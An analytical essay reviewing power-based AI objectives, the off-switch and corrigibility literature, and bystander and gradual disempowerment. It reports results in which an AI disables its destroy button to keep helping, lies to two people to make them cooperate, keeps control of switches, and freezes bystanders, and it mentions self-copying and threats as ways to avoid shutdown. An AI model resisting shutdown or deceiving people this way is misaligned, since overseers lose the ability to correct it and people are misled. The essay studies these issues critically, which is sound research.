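An assistant that serves several people has to weigh one person's power against another's, and someone will eventually want to switch it off. Heitzig and Potham designed an objective for both situations. They measure power by the goals a person could attain, rather than in bits of information, and derive much of their formula from axioms. An AI that maximizes this objective often leaves its pause button working but usually disables a button that would destroy it.

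### The formula

A goal here is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the garden. The AI doesn't guess which goal a person has. It needs a list of goals that people might have and a model of how they would behave if they had each one. It then works out five things:

1. *Capability*, C, is the discounted chance that the person attains a given goal. It is 1 once they have attained it. Before that, it is γ_h times the capability expected at the next step, so a goal that is certain to come in three steps has C = γ_h³.
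2. *Individual power* is I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over all possible goals. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining any of them has log₂k bits.
3. *Combined power* is P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all people.
4. *Long-term power* is L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_rᵗ · 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ], where the sum runs over future steps t and E averages over possible futures.
5. The *policy* gives each action a probability proportional to 2^(β_r·Q), where Q is the long-term power that the AI expects after that action.

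| Parameter | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|
| γ_h (0 to 1) | Goals that people need longer to attain count for more |
| γ_r (0 to 1) | People's power in the distant future counts for more |
| ζ (above 1) | Reliable goals count for more than doubtful ones |
| ξ (above 0) | The least powerful people get more protection |
| η (above 0) | Steady power scores higher than power that rises and falls |
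| ρ (above 0) | The AI avoids uncertainty more strongly |
| β_r (above 0) | The AI takes the highest-scoring action more consistently |

The last step is a soft maximization, in which the AI favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham want this because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a full maximizer might drive the missed aspects to terrible levels.

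### What the axioms settle

The axioms determine the formula for individual power, except for ζ and the unit. If each goal contributes separately and adding a goal the person can't attain changes nothing, power must depend on a sum over goals. Another axiom requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so chances of 0.9 and 0.1 count for more than two chances of 0.5. Another requires that multiplying all chances by the same factor never changes which situation gives more power. Together, these axioms imply that each goal's term in the sum is C^ζ, with ζ above 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that power in two unconnected worlds add up.

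Heitzig and Potham choose ζ = 2 for symmetry. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes happens has log₂k bits of power, and at ζ = 2 a person facing k equally likely outcomes that they can't influence has −log₂k bits.

Under one axiom for combined power, adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. Under another, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. Together with similar axioms about independence and delay, these determine the formula in step 3 except for ξ.

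The axioms leave the other choices more open. Heitzig and Potham made delay lower capability in the simplest way, because they found stricter axioms hard to defend. For time and uncertainty, they chose among the three forms the axioms allow for each, picking those that favour steady power and low risk. Setting ρ = 1 also lets the AI calculate L one step at a time.

### Two people and four rooms

Suppose Ann and Ben each might want to end up in any one of four rooms. The AI can choose among three plans. With ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and no discount for delay, they score as follows:

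| Plan | Ann's power | Ben's power | Combined power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann can reach four rooms, Ben only one | 2 bits | 0 bits | −0.32 |
| Each can reach two rooms | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Ann can reach two rooms; Ben can try for any of the four but gets the right one half the time | 1 bit | 0 bits | −0.58 |

The equal plan wins, and it would still win if Ann could reach a million rooms under the first plan. With Ben at 0 bits, combined power approaches 0 as Ann's power grows but never reaches it. If everyone starts with 1 bit and ξ = 1, no gain to one person can make up for taking away another person's only bit. At ξ = 2, even gains to three people can't make up for it.

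Suppose one plan gives both people 1 bit in each of two periods, and another gives them 2 bits in the first period and none in the second. With η and ρ at 1 and γ_r near 1, long-term power is −1 under the steady plan and −1.32 under the other. An AI with β_r = 5 would choose the steady plan about three times out of four.

Every person and every period adds to the sum inside the logarithm and so lowers the score. Two people with 1 bit each have a combined power of 0, while one such person alone has 1. A world that stops after the first period would score 0, while one that continues unchanged would score −1. Unless the model runs equally long and keeps the same list of people whatever the AI does, the AI would have a reason to prevent births or end the world early. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings, and the incentive to prevent births is one such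 problem.

### Which goals go on the list

The list of goals largely determines what counts as help. If it contains only "be in the kitchen", "be in the study" and "be in the workshop", a dimmer on the kitchen lamp adds nothing and unlocking the workshop adds 0.58 bits. If every state is a separate goal, the dimmer again scores higher than unlocking the workshop, as it did under empowerment and POWER.

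Heitzig and Potham require only that every state belong to at least one goal. They suggest taking the list of goals from what language models have learned about the things people generally want, which needs no data about the particular person. But they acknowledge that a list can split some goals into many more variants than others, and that someone could manipulate it. They also consider making every state a goal instead, which removes the need for a list and makes the calculation easier but brings back the problem with the dimmer.

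They also mention a compromise in which the AI starts with no idea of a person's goals and gradually gives more weight to those the person seems to have. How fast it learns would determine how close it comes to an assistance game. This looks like the most practical version, though it loses the advantage of never having to guess what the person wants.

### Menus, confirmations and commitments

An AI that maximizes empowerment would offer as many options as it could. An AI that maximizes the objective in this section would stop earlier, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a longer menu. Suppose a person is noisily rational, as in the theorem of Myers and colleagues, and the option they want is worth 1 and the rest 0. Among k options, they choose the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). Under the formula for individual power, their power is then highest when the menu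 has (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is about 6 at β = 2 and ζ = 2.

| Options offered (β = 2, ζ = 2) | Chance of choosing the right one | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits |

At the best menu size, the person still makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, and the error rate approaches 50% for a more careful person with a longer menu. Many people would want a shorter menu than that, although Heitzig and Potham say this AI will avoid overwhelming people.

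The AI also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person wants A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI acts once it gets the same answer k times in a row and starts again if the answers differ. With γ_h = 0.99, the person's capability for either goal is 0.891 at k = 1, 0.964 at k = 2 and 0.958 at k = 3. Capability is highest at k = 2, so the AI asks for confirmation once, which cuts the chance of doing the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%.

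*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier paper by the same two authors, calculated two requests from the same figures because it didn't discount the first round of questions. Both results are for an AI that considers only the person's present power. A more far-sighted AI would ask more often, since the person keeps the choice until the AI acts.

Heitzig and Potham prove that, with one fully rational person, an AI that fully maximizes its objective does best to bind itself at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway. The person can then plan around that policy, and loses nothing because the AI's behaviour is the same.

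Their earlier paper gives an example with two tasks, A and B, and two buttons. If the AI does A at once, the person has 0 bits of power. If it waits and reacts to the buttons without explaining them, the person can only press one at random and has −1 bit at ζ = 2. If it promises to do A for one button and B for the other, a person who never makes mistakes has 1 bit.

The promise is worth less to someone who makes mistakes. If they press the right button with probability v, they have log₂(2v²) bits, which is above 0 only when v is above 0.71. If a person is wrong 30% of the time, the AI would score higher on its own measure by picking a task itself. But if that person is equally likely to want either task, they would get the one they want 70% of the time with the buttons and 50% without them. The preference for reliability can therefore take a useful choice away from people who find choosing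 hard.

### The gridworld experiment

The earlier paper also tested its version of the objective on a small grid. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the goal square, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. The settings were ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and β_r = 5, with both discount rates at 0.99.

The program first learned how the person would behave for each possible goal, and then the robot learned its own policy. In all five training runs, the robot picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This behaviour was not new, since Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper had already learned to open a door and to keep a passage clear. The experiment had only one person and no comparison with another method, and the robot had no off switch.

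### The two buttons

In Proposition 10, Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI's off switch. A person can attain y goals with the AI's help and x without it, where x is smaller. A pause button stops the AI until the person restarts it, and a destroy button stops it for good. The AI decides which buttons work. Each working button adds one goal, because the person can then also pause or destroy the AI. At every step, the person presses pause with probability p and destroy with probability q.

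They conclude that for most parameter values the AI disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless p, q or the difference between y and x is too large. The person loses only a little help during a pause but would lose all future help if the AI were destroyed, and one extra goal seldom makes up for that.

The table applies the paper's formulas with y = 100, γ_r = 0.99, p = q = 1%, and ξη = 1. It shows the discounted loss, 2^(−L), so lower is better.

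| Goals without the AI (x) | Both buttons disabled | Only pause works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.046 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 1.004 | 1.743 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.070 | 5.504 |

In the first row, the AI leaves only the pause button working. It would leave the destroy button working too if the person pressed it in fewer than about 0.08% of steps. In the other two rows, it disables both. With these settings and the destroy button out of use, the pause button stays on only when

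γ_r · p < (x + 1)/(y(y − x))

The AI therefore tolerates a pause in up to about 9.2% of steps when x is 90, 1.0% when x is 50 and 0.12% when x is 10. It accepts less pausing the more it helps. The earlier paper is more reassuring. For the same figures, it finds that the AI disables both buttons only if x is about 1 or less, whereas the later formulas put that threshold at about 49.

Two assumptions also favour the pause button. The first, used in the formulas, is that the person restarts the AI at the next step 99% of the time. If a pause lasted 20 steps on average, the AI would disable the pause button in the first row as well. The second, used in the proposition, is that the AI fully maximizes its objective. Under soft maximization with β_r = 5, an AI choosing once among the three arrangements in the first row would leave only the pause button working 37% of the time, disable both buttons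 35% of the time and leave both working 28% of the time, because the arrangements' scores are close.

### Protecting people or resisting them

The theorems on power-seeking left open whether an AI with this goal would avoid shutdown. Proposition 10 shows that it often would. The AI places no value on its own survival, but it avoids destruction because it expects people to lose power without it.

Heitzig and Potham write that it isn't clear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. Their argument has some merit. If somebody hits the destroy button by accident in 1% of steps, a useful machine will last about 100 steps, and most engineers would put a cover over the button. The AI in Proposition 10 can't add a similar safeguard, but it might choose to if it could. Requiring two presses would cut the accident rate to 0.01% if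 accidents were independent, and in the first row the AI would then leave the button working.

A critic would reply that people most need an off switch when the AI is wrong about how much it helps. Suppose the AI estimates that people can attain 100 goals with its help and 90 without it, but the true number with its help is 80. People would be better off destroying it, but it would disable the button because it acts on its own estimate. To the person at the button, it would look the same as an AI that disables the button to preserve itself. The critic has the stronger case here because the model treats every press as a random event and leaves out the possibility that someone presses the button because they have noticed a problem.

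An AI that doubts its own objective can learn from a person pressing its off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this result from the off-switch game, an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Suppose an AI's plan is worth 1 if it is good, −1 if it is bad and 0 if it is stopped, and let b be the probability that it is bad. Acting at once is worth 1 − 2b on average. Letting a person decide is worth 1 − b − e if the person misjudges the plan with probability e. The AI should therefore let them decide whenever e is smaller than b. An AI that is 99.9% sure of its plan would defer only to someone who is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. *The Veto Variable* notes that deference weakens when the AI is overconfident or the person is unreliable. The AI in Proposition 10 has no doubt about whether it helps.

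The problem remains when the measure is used as a limit instead of a target. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that formal measures of power may not be suitable for an AI to optimize. Heitzig and Potham also consider an AI that pursues some other task while keeping long-term human power from falling. In the first row of the table, where both buttons start disabled, such an AI could switch on the pause button but would not be allowed to switch on the destroy button.

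### Side effects

The AI may end up with more power than the people it serves. In an example from the earlier paper, it opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control some aspect of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The AI hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that people can't use would delay the next box. If each box has ten switches and people can read the labels on four, then after ten boxes people have 40 switches and the AI has 60.

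The AI doesn't use its switches unless doing so helps it open more boxes. But if some switches could destroy the world, an AI that maximizes softly has some chance of flipping one by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI should plan as if it will make many mistakes, but make few when it acts. They consider it debatable whether an AI gaining power is a problem if people gain power too. The answer depends on whether the AI's objective stays sound, since people couldn't take back the 60 switches if it didn't.

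The AI may also deceive people. In another example, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other's is 1. If neither does, each has a chance of 1/6. A rational person cooperates only if they expect the other not to, so the AI can get both to cooperate by telling each that the other won't. At ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, combined power is −1.83 with this lie, compared with −3.32 when both know what the other will do and only one cooperates.

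Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI expects them to do. The penalty would discourage this lie, but it is a separate honesty rule, added because the measure of power doesn't include one.

In a third example, the AI can provide a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. If the person has 100 attainable goals and γ_r = 0.99, the AI provides the pill only if the chance that they take it is below about one in a million per step. Many people would accept that limit for a coma pill, but the same calculation would apply to JenniferRM's considered decision to end her life after 500 years.

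### Assuming that the AI will go wrong

As a fix, Heitzig and Potham propose making the AI assume that at each step there is a small chance it will stop working, start acting at random, or even start minimizing human power. The possibility of breaking down gives the AI a reason not to let people become dependent on it, and the possibility of turning harmful gives it a reason to leave people a way to stop it. Heitzig and Potham don't analyse how this would affect the two buttons.

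A simple calculation suggests that the effect could be large. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the AI's help, 90 without it and 10 once it has turned harmful. They press the destroy button by accident in 1% of steps, and on purpose in half of all steps once the AI is harmful. Leaving out the pause button and the extra goal that each button adds, the discounted losses are:

| Chance of turning harmful, per step | Destroy button disabled | Destroy button works |
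|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.055 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.088 | 1.056 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.811 | 1.066 |

A probability of about 1 in 16,000 per step that the AI turns harmful is enough to make it leave the button working. But this assumes that the button still works after the AI has turned harmful, and a harmful AI would disable it first. So the AI would have to make a binding commitment to give up control of the button before it turns harmful. The designers would also have to choose that probability themselves.

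### Making correction the target

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility itself the goal. The AI's only aim would be to empower a designated person, the principal, to guide, correct and control it. Potham also co-authored the human-power objective, but "empower" here refers only to the principal's power over the AI, not to their power to attain goals in general. The AI would protect itself only as the principal's tool, and an order to shut down would override that immediately. It would leave the destroy button working no matter how useful it believed itself to be.

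This description is hard to turn into an objective. An AI that maximized the principal's future ability to correct it might also resist destruction, because nobody can correct an AI that no longer exists. Potham and Harms rule this out by requiring unconditional deference, but they stipulate that requirement rather than derive it from a formula. In *5. Open Corrigibility Questions*, Harms (2024) asks whether "empowerment" captures the idea. An early attempt at a formula turned out to favour an AI that ruins the world.

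Experimental evidence is also missing. Essentially no empirical work on the proposal had followed by October 2025, when Wilbin interviewed Harms. In *AI corrigibility debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Harms calls corrigibility the most plausible way to build superintelligent AI without losing control, while Gillen doubts that aiming for it would lead to better behaviour on an early attempt.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps the AI's original goal but changes how the AI pursues it. The AI scores each action by the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal at no cost, and it considers only one step at a time. It therefore gains nothing by actually preventing them. Hudson shows that this method works for nearly any goal, and it produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and, through prompts, in language models. If the method also works when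 the goal is human power, the AI would judge its actions as though nobody could press the button, so it would have no reason to disable the button.

Thornley, the philosopher who wrote *The shutdown problem*, would give an AI no preference between histories of different lengths. According to *The Veto Variable*, this approach does not depend on uncertainty about the objective. Adopting it would require a large change to Heitzig and Potham's formula, which adds up power over time and so ranks a long period of help against a short one. The approach might also cover ways of avoiding shutdown that don't involve a button. Thornley points out that an AI could copy itself to new servers, make threats or block access to its power source, and Proposition 10 includes none of these.

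Unconditional deference can also lead an AI to carry out harmful orders. In one of Potham and Harms's proposed training examples, a principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and they label the AI's refusal a failure of corrigibility. They would rely on qualified principals, legal liability and technical limits on harmful actions to prevent such uses. The human-power objective includes everyone's power, so it gives the AI a reason to refuse an order that would disempower other people. The AI disables the destroy button for the same reason.

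## A bystander who shares the space with an assisted user

Heitzig and Potham's objective counts everyone's power, but most assistants work for one person and treat everybody else nearby as part of the environment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to these people, whom it calls bystanders. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can hardly find a time to meet.

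They compare two assistants in the same place with the same two people. One has learned to help the user, and the other, the reference, typically acts at random. *Bystander disempowerment* is the influence that the bystander loses because of the first assistant:

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over time with a discount. If D is above 0, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander.

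Oberman measures disempowerment against what the person could attain with no AI. Suppose a bystander has 2 bits when alone, 1.5 bits beside a random assistant that keeps getting in the way, and 1.6 bits beside the trained one. The trained assistant then disempowers the bystander by Oberman's baseline but not by Yang and colleagues'. The random-assistant baseline isolates the effect of the training, but a bystander would probably care more about the effect of having the machine there.

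### When losses outweigh gains

Theorem 4.3 gives a condition under which the trained assistant is guaranteed to disempower the bystander. It concerns *trade-off actions*, which raise the user's present and future empowerment above the reference level and lower the bystander's below it. If the trained assistant chooses these actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting losses exceed anything the bystander gains from the assistant's other actions, the bystander is worse off overall.

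For example, an assistant has one chance to push a box out of the user's way and into a hallway that the bystander needs. The trained assistant pushes it 90% of the time and a random assistant pushes it 20% of the time, a difference of 0.7. If the bystander loses 4 bits over the rest of the episode because of the push, the loss used in the theorem is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 bits. If the bystander gains at most 2 bits from the assistant's other behaviour, the net loss is at least 0.8 bits. If those gains could reach 3 bits, the theorem doesn't establish whether there is a net loss.

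The condition is hard to use as a warning. It counts all the harm that follows from an action, so a designer would need to know how the trained assistant behaves before checking it, and could then measure the bystander's loss directly. With repeated choices, adding up the harm from each action can also count the same lasting harm more than once. The theorem is more useful for directing attention to bottlenecks that the assistant controls.

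### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds that each contain a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. A person who reaches their goal square earns 1 point, and a new goal appears elsewhere. Neither person's points depend on the other's. An assistant with a body walks around and moves the boxes next to it, while one without a body can move any box on the grid. In some versions the assistant can also freeze the bystander.

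The main experiment used 400 random layouts on a 5×5 grid, with four sets of assistant abilities. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its abilities and objective.

The program that generates the layouts uses some boxes to trap the user and keeps the rest off the bystander's shortest path, so the user has much to gain from moving boxes and the bystander has more to lose than to gain. These rates therefore aren't estimates for homes or offices, but the layouts do show that the bystander can be harmed even when the two people's goals don't conflict.

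The measurement also differs from the definition, which uses the people's actual behaviour. Both people follow planned routes, so the definition would give them almost no effective empowerment. The program therefore tries each possible first action, lets everyone move at random for the next two steps, and records where the person ends up. A bystander who can step left or right in a long corridor would have 2 bits of empowerment if they controlled all three steps, because they could choose among four end points. If they control only the first step and the other two are random, they have 0.31 bits.

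The assistant also moves at random in these simulated steps, regardless of what it has learned to do. The measure therefore accounts for a box the assistant has already put in the hallway, but not for the assistant's habit of putting one there whenever the bystander approaches.

### Freezing the bystander

With freezing, the assistant that pursued the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, while the one that maximized the user's empowerment did so in 27%. This is the opposite of what one might expect, which is that an assistant with a specific goal would interfere less than one that opens up as many options as possible. The first assistant represents assistants that infer the user's goal, but Yang and colleagues told it the goal, so wrong guesses can't explain the harm.

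A small example suggests why the two differ. The user can step into a passage or a side room. A quarter of the time, a nearby bystander steps into the passage first, and a user who tries to enter it stays where they are.

| The bystander | User's one-step empowerment | Chance that a user who wants the passage gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1 bit | 75% |
| Is frozen outside the passage | 1 bit | 100% |
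| Is frozen in the passage | 1 bit | 0% |

An assistant that knows the user wants the passage gains by freezing the bystander outside it. An assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment gains nothing by doing so, because the user's two actions still have different results even if one result is that the user is stopped. It leaves the bystander alone because of this weakness in the empowerment measure, not out of concern for the bystander.

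It also depends on modelling the bystander as someone who wanders at random. Suppose the passage leads to five more squares, and the bystander is about to enter it and stay there. An assistant that predicted this would expect the user to lose all five squares, so it would have a reason to freeze the bystander first. An assistant that assumes random movement expects the obstruction to be brief. Giving the empowerment assistant a more accurate model of other people could therefore make it more harmful to them.

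The first version of *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports that an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment did learn to freeze the bystander. It did so more often as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose as the bystander's fell. This result comes from a single hand-designed grid, but it shows that the lower rate of 27% is no guarantee.

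### Blocking and neglect

Without freezing, the harm mostly came from boxes and narrow passages. In one layout from the first version, the assistant frees the user by pushing a box to the right, which shuts the bystander in a hallway. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards but never did, because its objective gave it no reason to.

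Limiting the assistant's abilities didn't stop it from disempowering the bystander. When it could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much. An assistant without a body couldn't block a passage by standing in it, but it still disempowered the bystander by moving boxes. In the later experiments, more capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the right objective could let a capable assistant help with less harm to others.

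### Counting the bystander too

The obvious change is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 variations of one layout, changing the positions of the goal and of a key that a person needs to enter it. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box across.

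The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. The appendix to the first version reverses the counts, with 51 layouts showing an increase and 55 showing none, so the correct share may be 48%. The gains were small. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended about 2% higher than beside a random assistant. The bystander also earned more points than under the original objective, and the user earned significantly fewer.

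Some of that loss may come from weighting both people equally. In the next example, the bystander starts with 1.5 bits, and the last four columns give the assistant's score under different objectives.

| Plan | User | Bystander | User only | Bystander at weight 0.1 | Equal weights | Equal weights, no credit for bystander's gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the hallway | 2.0 bits | 0.5 bits | 2.0 | 2.05 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
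| Step aside and leave the box | 2.0 bits | 1.5 bits | 2.0 | 2.15 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Free the user late and clear the bystander's way | 1.6 bits | 2.0 bits | 1.6 | 1.80 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

An assistant that counts only the user is indifferent between the first two plans. A small weight on the bystander prevents the needless harm without making the user worse off. With equal weights, the assistant starts to help the bystander in ways that do make the user worse off.

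The last column adapts a proposal by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) in *Be Considerate*. Their agents add other people's expected future reward to their own, weighting each person's reward by a "caring coefficient". In one version, an agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains none for leaving them better off. This version seems to suit a personal assistant better, since a bystander can reasonably expect somebody else's robot not to shut them in, but can't expect it to run their errands. The approach requires a model of what the others might want, which the joint empowerment objective doesn't need. However, joint empowerment requires the assistant to know what each bystander is able to do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

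### What three steps leave out

Someone in the middle of a large locked hall has the same three-step empowerment as someone in an open field. This matters little on a 5×5 grid, because with nothing in the way a person can reach 21 of the 25 squares within three moves from the centre, and 10 from a corner. In a real building, an assistant could close an exit at the far end of a corridor, and the bystander's three-step empowerment wouldn't change until they came within three steps of the exit.

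Measuring influence over only three steps can make a temporary loss look worse than a permanent one. In the first version, the freeze action lasted four steps, so a bystander who had just been frozen had no measured influence at all. If the bystander was free again on the fifth step and lost nothing else, that is a much smaller loss than a permanently blocked exit.

### Who counts as a principal

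One way to protect bystanders is to make them principals too, so that the assistant also acts on their behalf. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to a robot that learns the preferences of several people and maximizes the total of their rewards. This gives people a reason to mislead the robot. Allan Gibbard proved that any method of collective choice can be manipulated unless it lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes. For example, someone who mildly prefers paperclips can act as if they cared about nothing else and shift the robot's compromise toward paperclips.

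Fickinger and colleagues found that people have less reason to misrepresent their preferences when their demonstrations are real work that affects them. In a vote with three voters and three options, a third of possible preferences gave a voter a reason to be dishonest. The share fell to a ninth when each voter's own choice also affected them directly, as much as the robot's action did. An assistant that counts options avoids part of this problem because it doesn't need to learn anyone's preferences, but its designers still have to decide whose options it counts.

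Companies usually define an AI's principals narrowly. *Claude’s Constitution* lists Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Limits on harm protect other people. Guidance quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes a broader scheme by Gabriel and Keeling, in which alignment concerns every pair among the AI, the user, the developer and society.

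The contractor comparison suits the box in the hallway, because blocking an exit breaks a rule most people already accept. It is less helpful for the meeting rooms, because every booking leaves colleagues with fewer options, yet nobody thinks every booking is wrong. A measure of empowerment can show how much the colleagues lose, but not whether the manager was entitled to the room. When people compete for the same thing, an assistant also needs rules about fair shares, which the measure can't provide.

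### From one bystander to a society

Yang and colleagues suggest that assistants which unintentionally disempower bystanders could contribute to *gradual disempowerment*. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. These systems serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work. As AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, for instance, has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losing influence over one system then weakens people's influence over the others.

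The grid experiment supports one step of this argument, Kulveit and colleagues' claim that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its own instructions. The assistant with the box did exactly what its objective rewarded, and the bystander lost influence. But the user gained influence, whereas gradual disempowerment is a loss for people in general.

Suppose everyone in a group has an assistant that gives its user 1 bit and takes 0.05 bits from every other person, and that these losses add up. In a group of 11, each person is 0.5 bits better off than if nobody had an assistant. In a group of 21 the gains and losses cancel, and in a group of 51 each person is 1.5 bits worse off. Anyone who gave up their assistant would lose another bit, so no one has a reason to be the first to do it. Yang and colleagues didn't test this case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable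 nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews experiments in which groups of AI agents went wrong together, but notes that none established that the individual agents were fully aligned to begin with.

Sharma and colleagues expect that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI acting alone. A person without an assistant would then be much like the bystander on the grid. If the teams win on speed or skill but their work reflects their members' values poorly, more and more of the economy and culture would depart from what people value, even though a human took part in each piece of work.

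The larger argument remains disputed and hard to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework defining it, even for military systems alone. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

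Those indicators could move in the opposite direction from a count of personal options. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through public payments, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Each person could then travel and buy more, and would score higher on most measures of optionality, while people collectively had less and less say over the economy's direction.
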